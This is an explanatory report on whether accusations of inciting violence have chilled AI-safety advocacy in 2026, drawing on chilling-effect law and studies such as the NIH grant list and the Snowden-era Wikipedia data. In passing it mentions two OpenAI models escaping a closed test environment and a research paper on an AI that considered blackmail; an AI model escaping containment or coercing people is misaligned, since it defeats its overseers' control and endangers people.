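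In 1975 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Philadelphia police could lawfully compile files on political activists and share them with other police forces. But it allowed the activists to sue over the police revealing names on national television and giving information to people outside law enforcement. That distinction could soon matter for AI critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would let companies and federal agencies exchange more information about US citizens. His sources think the main result would be more surveillance of critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, also supports the designation, so some of the industry's critics share the aim of protecting data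 centres from attack.

In 1989 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let churches sue over immigration agents' secret recordings of their services. The court counted the resulting loss of worshippers as a concrete injury, unlike the general unease in *Laird*. PauseAI US could try the same argument if volunteers left after learning that an officer had joined its meetings under a false name, but it would need to show who had left and why.

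## What studies of chilling effects have found

American courts usually dismiss lawsuits from people who complain only that fear has made them speak less, so most evidence about self-censorship comes from researchers. They have interviewed scientists whom politicians attacked, counted visits to web pages and tracked dissidents' posts before and after prison. Most studied surveillance, arrest or threats to funding, and few studied people whom officials blamed for a stranger's violence.

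### Why lawful speakers hold back

The legal theorist Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the first full explanation of why people don't say things they "lawfully could, and indeed, should" say. Laws are often vague, courts make mistakes, and a defence costs money even if it succeeds. A rational person who knows her words are lawful still has to consider that a court might decide otherwise.

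Suppose a researcher has written an article accusing an AI company of recklessness. She is sure the article is lawful, but she puts the chance that the company will sue at 1 in 50 and the cost of a successful defence at $200,000. Publishing would therefore have an expected cost of $4,000, and the magazine would pay her $300. Her readers might gain far more than $4,000 from the article, but she alone bears the cost, so she drops it. The Supreme Court gives speakers a margin for error in threats cases partly because of reasoning like this.

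Judges rarely have evidence that a margin of extra protection for speech works. In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), Kendrick, a law professor, points out that a judge who relies on the chilling effect has to predict what people would say under a different rule, and how much more that would be than they say now. She accepts that some rules silence lawful speakers and that courts should take this into account, but she argues that the evidence is too weak to justify choosing one rule over a slightly different one. For example, prosecutors must prove intent in incitement cases but only recklessness in threats cases, and nobody has measured how many lawful speakers each standard protects.

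Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that fear of the law is the main cause of chilling effects. He cites a large body of research showing that people often don't know what the law says, don't weigh costs and benefits as Schauer assumed, and respond only modestly to the threat of legal penalties. He thinks people who are unsure how to behave mostly copy what seems acceptable to those around them, so that some fall silent but more keep speaking and say something more conventional. *The Conforming Effect* (2015) also uses social psychology to connect surveillance with conformity.

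Much of the research that Penney cites concerns crime, and burglars may weigh legal risks less carefully than a university's lawyers do. Institutions do weigh them, and the insurers that refused to cover the Midas Project after its dispute with OpenAI were weighing a legal risk much as Schauer described. Schauer's theory may therefore fit organisations better than individuals.

If Penney is right, a court ruling that protects extinction warnings would change little for a young researcher whose colleagues disapprove when she mentions extinction.

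### Scientists on a hostile list

The study closest to the incitement charge concerns scientists whom politicians criticised but never punished. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer meant to ask the NIH about ten grants but mistakenly sent it a list of more than 250, held by 157 researchers. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed the grants, defended every one and withdrew no money.

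For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of these researchers two to three years later and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162 people involved, and 82 replied.

| What the researchers reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect | 71% |
| Felt nervous, fearful or even "paranoid" about the political climate | 54% |
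| Removed potentially controversial words from later applications | 51% |
| Dropped a study or decided not to renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Felt more committed to finishing and publicising their research | About 10% |

Researchers removed words including "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange". One researcher told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Four changed careers or moved because of the controversy, including one who left academic research. The researchers who felt more committed to their work also censored themselves.

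More than half of the researchers thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only about a third thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that they felt safe because they had already changed what they wrote. All but eight had applied to the NIH again.

Her figures have several weaknesses, most of which she acknowledges. She asked people to remember decisions from years earlier, and scientists always adjust their proposals to suit funders. About half of those she contacted did not reply. Three refused because they feared that someone would subpoena the data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be biased in either direction. She also had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list. NIH officials often advised applicants to avoid certain words, so some researchers who were not on the list probably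 avoided them too.

Even so, the study is good evidence that official criticism can change what experts write when no penalty follows. It also suggests that most will change their wording but keep their subject. Rewording did limited damage at the NIH, where a scientist could describe a study of sex workers in other terms and reviewers would understand. An AI researcher could likewise apply for money to study "loss of control" instead of extinction. But the wording matters more in a public warning, because a newspaper reader who sees "loss of control" may not realise that the writer expects people to die.

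Politicians have since used lists of grants with more serious consequences. In February 2025 Senator Ted Cruz published a database of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that he said promoted left-wing ideology, and that spring the foundation cancelled over 1,000 grants, some of them on his list. Scientists who then removed words from their applications had reason to fear losing funding, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of the effect of criticism alone.

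### Readers after the Snowden disclosures

Researchers could compare what people did online before and after Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency, because the news came suddenly, in June 2013.

For a 2016 study, Penney chose 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor the media, such as "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "eco-terrorism". He asked 415 people online to rate the topics, and they said they would be somewhat more likely to avoid them if they knew the government was watching. He then counted the articles' monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in all. He fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the June 2013 surveillance leaks and measured the gap between the lines in that month.

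| Wikipedia articles | Fall in views in June 2013 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism articles | Over 30% | Yes |
| The same, without the article on Hamas | Just under 25% | Yes |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive | About 26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies, without two outliers | About 19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | About 2% | No |
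| All of English Wikipedia | About 15% | Yes |

Views of the terrorism articles fell more than Wikipedia's traffic as a whole, as expected if there was a chilling effect. But the difference was about 10 percentage points, much smaller than the headline figure of 30 per cent.

The comparison between articles on terrorism and articles on security agencies depends on the method. In the table, views of the security agency articles fell by 19 per cent, almost as much as views of the terrorism articles. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls were 25 per cent for the terrorism articles and 7 per cent for the security agency articles.

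Penney's evidence that the effect lasted is weaker, because it depends on leaving out the Wikipedia article on Hamas, which drew far more views during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article included, the trend in views after June 2013 was not significantly different from the trend before. Without it, views had been rising by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and fell by about 26,000 a month afterward. Penney had good reason to leave the article out, and he reported both results.

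The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised the care of Penney's study but noted that it counted only desktop views of the terrorism articles, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for English Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms. Some of the long decline in views of the terrorism articles may therefore be due to readers switching to phones, though that would not explain a sudden fall in a single month. Penney also could not tell which country readers were in, or whether they had looked up the same subject on another site.

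Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, had already used a similar design to study Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how sensitive each term was, including whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. The reported fall in searches for sensitive terms is about 5 per cent in some versions of their paper and roughly 10 per cent in others. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called one news report's claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration" and described the change as small but definite. The data came from Google Trends, which gives an index of how popular a search is, not a count of searches.

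Both studies measured reading rather than speaking. The incitement charge could affect readers too. For example, someone curious about AI risk might not join a campaign group's server in case the police look at its members. A count of silenced advocates would leave her out, because she had not yet become an advocate.

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, came closer to measuring speech. She reminded a random subset of about 250 participants that the NSA monitors Americans' online activity, then asked participants whether they would comment on a Facebook post about US air strikes. Fisher (2016) reports in *Mass Surveillance Has a "Chilling Effect" on Online Expression* that people who said they had "nothing to hide" held back most when they thought others disagreed. This fits Penney's theory better than Schauer's, since people who trust the authorities have little reason to expect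 prosecution. But participants only said what they would do about an invented post, and they might have behaved differently among real friends.

### Climate scientists accused of alarmism

Opponents of climate policy have long called climate scientists alarmists, much as people who warn of AI extinction are called "doomers". In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past projections with what later happened and found that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had exaggerated them. Brysse and colleagues called this habit "erring on the side of least drama". In 2007, for example, the UN climate panel left possible faster ice-sheet flow out of its main range for sea-level rise because its models could not represent it.

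Brysse and her colleagues blamed the underestimates on scientific culture more than on fear. Scientists value restraint and tend to demand stronger evidence for a dramatic result than for an unremarkable one, and accusations of alarmism may strengthen the habit. But they inferred these motives from the projections. A panel that leaves out a process it cannot model may underestimate the danger even if no one on it fears critics.

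Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, in *Seepage* (2015), argued that critics had changed the language scientists used. After the unusually hot year of 1998, opponents of climate policy said that global warming had stopped. Climate scientists then began writing about a "pause" or "hiatus", although the long-term trend had not changed and short-term fluctuations were nothing new. Lewandowsky and his colleagues suggested three psychological reasons:

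- People accused of fitting a stereotype, such as the alarmist scientist, may overcorrect to avoid confirming it.
- A loud minority can make others think that their own opinion is less common than it is.
- People often assume that propaganda affects others but not themselves, and adjust what they say to suit those others.

The argument is weakened by the fact that scientists had a legitimate reason to study why warming had slowed for a few years, and some may have used "hiatus" only because others did. Lewandowsky and his colleagues gave a plausible account of how critics' language spreads, but they did not measure how many scientists would have used other words if nobody had accused them.

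If AI researchers behave in the same way, someone who privately puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent might say 5 per cent on television to avoid sounding like a "doomer". This would be harder to detect than the climate scientists' caution, because temperature and sea-level measurements eventually showed which climate projections were too low, while no later measurement could show that a 5 per cent chance of extinction should have been 20.

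### Imprisoned critics and their followers

Punishing well-known critics does not always quieten their audience. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied prominent Saudis whom the government had imprisoned for what they said online, and analysed Google searches and more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017.

The former prisoners criticised the government less after their release, but their Twitter followers criticised it more, attacking the royal family and calling for regime change. The arrests led more people to search for the prisoners' names. Other prominent Saudis carried on much as before.

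If blame from officials works in the same way, a White House adviser who attacks Eliezer Yudkowsky's book may bring it more readers. But a Saudi follower could post under a false name, whereas an academic who warns about AI usually relies on her own name and reputation to be believed. Pan and Siegel could also study only people who kept tweeting, so they may have missed followers who closed their accounts in fear. An adviser's post is also far milder than prison. It would probably frighten Yudkowsky less than the Saudi government frightened its prisoners, but it would also give the public less reason to sympathise with him.

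### Measuring what people don't say

The easiest way to find out whether people censor themselves is to ask them, but their answers may be inaccurate. After the Snowden disclosures, 28 per cent of the American writers who answered a survey by PEN America, a writers' organisation, said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. Penney notes that people tend to report more worry about privacy than their behaviour shows. Some have a reason to exaggerate, like the activists who needed to show a judge that the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act had harmed them. Surveys can also miss self-censorship, because frightened people may not answer and a scientist who has toned down a paper may remember it as good judgement.

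Comparisons over time are also difficult. In a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 college teachers in the United States, the free speech group FIRE found that 35 per cent had recently toned down their writing for fear of controversy. In a 1954 survey, during the McCarthy era's anti-communist campaigns, the figure was 9 per cent. But the earlier survey covered only social scientists, and people today may find it easier to admit to self-censorship, so the figures do not prove that such fear is four times as common among teachers now.

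*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which between 4 and 11 per cent of faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research, while 34 per cent had felt pressure from peers to avoid controversial work. These results support Penney's claim that colleagues matter at least as much as rules.

Web traffic data avoids the problem of people exaggerating their reactions, because they don't know a researcher is counting their visits. But the data shows only that people stopped visiting a page, not why. A drop in visits caused by a change in what phones can display may look like fear. Fear may also go unnoticed if curious newcomers replace the readers who leave, as happened during the Gaza conflicts.

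In 2013, Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer measured silence more directly, using Facebook data. Over 17 days they tracked 3.9 million users and recorded each time someone typed more than a few characters but did not post them within ten minutes. They did not record the words. Of these users, 71 per cent abandoned at least one post or comment. People delete drafts because they are dull, badly written or unkind, so most of this silence had nothing to do with fear of the authorities. A study that counts abandoned warnings about AI would have to allow for the same reasons.

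Political scientists use list experiments when they expect people to hide the truth. Suppose they show half of a sample four harmless statements and ask only how many apply, so that nobody reveals which. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I have avoided saying in public that AI could cause extinction." If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30 per cent of people have avoided saying it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China in 2019 and found support for the government about 25 percentage points lower than direct questions suggested. The estimates are imprecise, so researchers need thousands of participants, and there may not be enough AI safety researchers for a reliable result.

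### Blame from officials and rivals

American lawyers usually use the term "chilling effect" only for government actions. Youn (2013), for example, defines it as a government action that indirectly deters a speaker. On that definition, an investor who calls safety advocates accomplices does not create a chilling effect, even if the advocates stop speaking as a result.

European judges have taken a broader view. Nationalists filed repeated criminal complaints against Taner Akçam, a Turkish historian who described the mass killing of Armenians in 1915 as genocide. He was never convicted, but he said he had stopped writing about the subject. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this had harmed him, whereas an American court would probably have called his silence self-inflicted. The European judges thought that opinions on public matters are vulnerable, and that the mere possibility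 of interference "by the authorities or by private parties" can be a burden (quoted in Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2025).

The research suggests that blame changes behaviour most when it is personal. Penney predicts that more individual threats will change behaviour more, and the scientists Kempner studied knew that their own names were on the list. Sriram Krishnan's post blamed a group, "the doomers", so most advocates could assume he meant somebody else. A letter from an official to one researcher's university would probably have a much stronger effect.

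Chilling effects also depend on whom people want to please. If people mostly conform to those around them, the same accusation could make some quieter and others more outspoken. A researcher at an AI company, where colleagues may already find talk of extinction embarrassing, might say less. A volunteer at a campaign group, whose friends admire people who stand up to officials, could become more strident. Penney thinks that chilling effects can encourage polarising speech when a group expects it. A survey that averaged the researcher's and volunteer's responses might find no change, although the public would be hearing less from the expert and more from the activist.

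Fear of a speaker can silence people too, as David Skorton worried it would at the University of Iowa. Norton (2025) argues in *Fear and Free Speech* that people who fear for their physical safety often say less and speak differently. A study that measured only safety advocates would therefore miss some of the speech lost to fear.

A 2025 federal case shows how strong the evidence of a chilling effect can be when officials go beyond accusations. The Trump administration had arrested and tried to deport several foreign students and academics over their pro-Palestinian activism, and had accused some of them of supporting terrorism. At a trial in Boston, professors who were not US citizens testified that they had given up protests, travel or writing as a result. Judge William Young ruled that September that the policy had unlawfully suppressed their speech. He could rely on testimony about particular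 decisions without needing a survey, but these professors feared arrest as well as the accusation.

Levy stresses in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, her reply to Penney, that chilling effects also affect some people more than others. An AI researcher on a temporary visa has more to lose from an official's displeasure than a tenured citizen does, and a volunteer has no employer whose lawyers can help. Kempner surveyed only scientists who had already won their own grants, so her figures leave out any students who read about the list and chose another subject.

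## What AI researchers and campaigners have said since the attack

If accusations of incitement have frightened safety advocates, their behavior since April 2026 should show it. They might have issued fewer extinction warnings or used softer words. Open letters might have attracted fewer signatures, donors and event hosts might have withdrawn, and campaign groups might have lost members. Each could have other causes, but if the accusations had silenced people on a large scale, at least some of these changes would probably have appeared by December.

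### The warnings of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In a thread of seven posts he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

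Earlier resignations drew far smaller audiences. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic two months before the attack on Altman's home and warned that "the world is in peril", got about a million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon. He also warns that a post can spread because people copy an opinion that seems widespread, whether or not it is true.

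An audience of that size shows that people were willing to listen to an extinction warning, but the responses of Coxon's colleagues are better evidence of whether people were willing to issue one. Within an hour and a half Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected nine such statements from current and former staff of the leading companies. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would not estimate the chance of extinction but described the pace of development as "frankly terrifying".

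More senior people have also warned about AI's risks. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board the day after Coxon's thread, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked companies and governments to cooperate on the speed of AI development and to let in more outside observers. He wrote in the essay that AI might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to Franzen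 (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction, but Senator Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). In November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer rights organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies partly on company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

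This record is very hard to reconcile with a general chilling of safety advocacy. Five months after a White House adviser blamed "the doomers" for a firebombing, employees of the companies under threat were warning of extinction under their own names. Coxon's accusation that the companies were gambling with people's lives was also fairly harsh, though milder than the words on Mowshowitz's list, such as "murderers".

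However, nobody seems to have published a monthly count of extinction warnings, so people may have held back in April and May without anyone noticing. Also, nearly all the people who made news in September worked for AI companies or had recently left one. Their willingness to speak is weak evidence that a student on a visa, or a volunteer who had chatted with Moreno-Gama online, would do the same.

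### Why senior staff soften their words

One of Coxon's posts suggests that some people's public warnings are milder than their actual views. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he had heard the same people express fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but Hubinger quoted the post when he called Coxon correct.

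The reason Coxon gave is that they want to sound sensible. That worry about reputation predates the attack. Most of his three years in the industry came before April 2026. In June 2024, six of the 13 current and former laboratory employees who signed an open letter about safety oversight withheld their names.

Employers probably also explain some of the softening. AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees receive only after staying for a set time. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due, and that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Most people would hesitate to give up that much money. Others say money would not stop them. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of everyone surviving.

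A survey by Movchan Agency supports the same conclusion. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82 per cent of the AI workers who took part had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing shares. This is the agency's own survey, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The survey also asked about private meetings, where nobody could accuse a speaker of inciting strangers, so the incitement charge cannot be the main reason people kept quiet there.

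The accusation of incitement could still add to researchers' worry about their reputations, giving them another reason to use mild words so that they don't sound like the people officials blame for a firebombing. Coxon's remark doesn't show how much this matters, because he was not comparing what people said before April with what they said afterwards.

When employees rushed to agree on 9 September, Zeteo's writers thought that those who replied seemed to have been "holding it in". If so, many of them had kept quiet about a risk they took seriously, then spoke up within hours. Neither the law nor the incitement charge had changed overnight, but a colleague had spoken first and others had visibly approved. That fits Jonathon Penney's theory that people mostly copy what seems acceptable to those around them. Johnston calls it a "preference cascade", in which people reveal an opinion they had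 hidden once they see that others share it.

Some softening also has nothing to do with fear. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), published five months before the attack, reports a test of different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaigner who switched from extinction to unemployment in May 2026 might have done so because of these results.

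Some audiences reward alarm instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a YouTuber, Drew Spartz, whose video about an AI that considered blackmail had flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Campaigners therefore have an incentive to sound alarming as well as pressure to soften their warnings, and that incentive may be stronger online than in a newspaper interview.

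Company leaders have reasons of their own to choose gentler language. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, urged the industry in April to talk about AI better. In July The Wall Street Journal found executives reconsidering both their personal security and how they talk about their products. Five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it had slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. An executive who tones down his forecasts after hearing that is afraid of attackers, and may not care about being called a "doomer". Executives have also had a legal reason for caution since November, because the nonprofits' suit treats their warnings as evidence against their companies.

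Among campaigners, PauseAI's wording shows the attack's influence most clearly. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI wrote that "we are not so-called doomers", explaining that it thinks a pause is achievable, and that it offers "a vision of hope" alongside its account of the risks. Its accusers had just used the "doomer" label. PauseAI still warned of extinction, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate. Some campaigners had wanted more hopeful messages before the attack. Stop AI's leaders quarrelled with Sam Kirchner over this in November 2025.

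### Signatures, money and members

The number of signatures has gone up. An open letter in July 2026 urged Washington to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who work at the leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that they signed after two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment. Asking for a slower pace is easier than saying that AI may kill everyone, as signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement did in 2023. The number of signatures alone therefore does not prove that people were equally willing to mention extinction. Still, a letter that asks for a policy has less need to describe the danger than a one-sentence statement written to name it.

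As far as press reports show, no donor has publicly abandoned an AI safety group because of the attack, though a donor who quietly decided against a first grant would not appear in those reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer found groups spending more on publicity soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects for videos and other material about AI safety, and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was paying popular YouTube channels to cover the subject, because one paid video had drawn 1.6 million views while all the videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000. Hank Green, whose science channel made one of the paid videos, defended it though he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill people. These groups had made most of their plans before April, so their spending shows only that they did not retreat.

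Campaign groups' comments to Goldman in the days after the attack are the best evidence of a narrower effect. Some Stop AI members were anxious, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US felt "smeared". Elmore began getting questions about the suspect as soon as she landed in Washington, and she described going "back and forth" between a lobbying trip she was proud of and having to comment on a crime. The accusation therefore took up her time and attention, which are limited in a small group.

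Elmore's group, PauseAI US, controls its messaging, but this is weaker evidence of silencing because it began earlier. In November 2025, when the group had to distance itself from Kirchner, it already required volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. The accusation of incitement may have made Elmore more careful, but she has not said that it stopped her or her volunteers from saying anything lawful.

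Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI has reported losing large numbers of members. PauseAI attributed the attempts to discredit its movement to "a handful of commentators", which suggests that it did not feel under heavy pressure, although it may have played the matter down to keep its volunteers calm. Stop AI's supporters continued to lock the doors of AI companies and go to jail for it.

### Who has most to lose

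Most of the public statements come from laboratory staff, but the incitement charge is a greater threat to safety advocates in other positions, who have different things to lose.

| Group | Main risk of speaking out | Main protection | What reporters have found since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Losing shares, a job or future jobs in the industry | Their own chief executives issue similar warnings | Many spoke out in September |
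| Academics | Losing grants or colleagues' respect | Tenure, for those who have it | No known case of a grant lost over an extinction warning |
| Grant-funded nonprofits | Losing donors or insurance; legal costs | Donors who share their concerns | Attacks on their funding, staff and politics |
| Street campaigners | Police attention, arrest, association with attackers | Most do not depend on the AI industry for a living | Anxiety among Stop AI's members |
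| Foreign nationals in the US | Losing the right to stay | The courts, if they can get a ruling in time | No known case over an extinction warning |

The accusation of incitement affects street campaigners most directly, because Moreno-Gama had joined their forums. Companies and police also watch them. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September on a system for following anti-AI activism. Anthropic has good reason to look for threats after the incident in its lobby, but a system that covers activism in general will also pick up people who only hold placards. A volunteer who learns of it may decide not to attend the next march.

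Nonprofits face different accusations. Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts that criticised safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, all of which spiked after Coxon resigned. The ones he singles out call effective altruism a "doomer cult", tie AI safety to the "woke left", criticise METR, and argue that existing liability laws make regulation unnecessary. None of these accuses advocates of inciting violence. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and its donors fund much AI safety work. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

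Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political funds or the White House. He has a stake in the dispute because he founded the Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed. He also searched for accounts that pushed this message, so his figures don't measure how common it was on X as a whole. But longer written attacks from the same weeks have similar themes. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticised METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, and Justin Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026) accused effective altruists of coordinating a campaign for a slowdown. By the autumn, nonprofit directors who were nervous about their wording were more likely to be thinking about their donors than about Moreno-Gama.

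Nonprofits were already nervous before the attack on an AI executive's home. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, published in October 2025, soon after OpenAI sent out its subpoenas, reported that many of their leaders would speak only anonymously, to spare their groups from retaliation.

Academics' silence is the hardest to interpret, because many who say nothing about extinction may not believe in it. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which suggested in late 2025 that most were not concerned. A year later, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, and a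 researcher can want a slowdown because of fraud or unemployment. But if opinion has moved that far, a professor's silence is slightly more likely to be caution now than it was in 2025.

Foreign nationals risk the most. The professors who testified in Boston in 2025 feared deportation over Gaza, and no one has reported that the United States has removed anybody for warning about AI. A British case shows how little a government may have to prove. In October 2026 it barred Andreas Malm, a climate scholar at Lund University in Sweden, days before he was due to speak in London, because his presence might not be "conducive to the public good". *Defend Academic Freedom* (2026), a statement signed by academics, said the decision could have a chilling effect on others. Malm has written in favour of sabotaging fossil fuel equipment, which PauseAI would never do, but a foreign researcher cannot be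 sure that an immigration officer will distinguish between the two.

Many people belong to more than one of these groups. A Chinese citizen who works at an American AI company and spends weekends with PauseAI could lose her job, shares and visa at once, so nobody would expect her to have replied to Coxon.

### An invented example: finding a chill while warnings increase

Public interest in AI risk grew greatly in 2026, which makes a chilling effect hard to detect. People who now hold back some of their views on extinction may still be saying more about it than they did the year before. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing people affected by the accusation of incitement with similar people who were not.

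Suppose researchers follow 100 volunteers from campaign groups that reporters linked to Moreno-Gama, and 100 from AI campaign groups that no reporter linked to him. They count the volunteers' public statements about the dangers of AI from May to October 2025, and again in the same months of 2026. The first count stops in October because in November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices over Kirchner, and critics were already blaming "doomer" rhetoric. The researchers also record which statements warn of extinction and which mention only milder dangers, such as job losses.

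| Invented counts | May–October 2025 | May–October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked groups, all warnings | 500 | 800 | +60% |
| Linked groups, extinction warnings | 300 | 330 | +10% |
| Other groups, all warnings | 500 | 900 | +80% |
| Other groups, extinction warnings | 200 | 360 | +80% |

Extinction warnings rose from 300 to 330 in the linked groups, but by 80 per cent in the other groups. If the linked groups' warnings had also risen by 80 per cent, their volunteers would have issued 540, which is 210 more than they did. The increase in the linked groups therefore doesn't show that nobody there went quiet.

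People may have rewritten some of the missing extinction warnings in softer terms. Milder warnings from the linked groups rose from 200 to 470, while an 80 per cent rise would have taken them only to 360. If the extra 110 were rewritten extinction warnings, nobody replaced the other 100. Advocates who soften their warnings and those who stop giving them would both count as chilled, but the public can still learn something from the softer warnings.

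The answer depends on what the researchers assume would have happened without the charge. If they assume both groups would have gained the same number of extinction warnings, rather than grown at the same rate, the linked groups should have reached 460, and only 130 warnings are missing. To choose between the two assumptions, they could check how the groups' counts changed in earlier years, such as when ChatGPT came out.

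The comparison could mislead the researchers in other ways. The linked volunteers issued more extinction warnings to begin with, so their count may have had less room to rise. If the charge also frightened volunteers in the other groups, the comparison would understate its effect. A few prolific posters could account for most of a gap, so the researchers should count the people who issued extinction warnings as well as the warnings themselves. They would need copies of posts saved at the time, since frightened people may delete old ones.

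They would also have to ask some of the volunteers why they changed, because the table would look the same if the charge had nothing to do with it. For example, a leader of one of the linked groups might have read the 2025 message tests in June and told everyone to talk about children and jobs.
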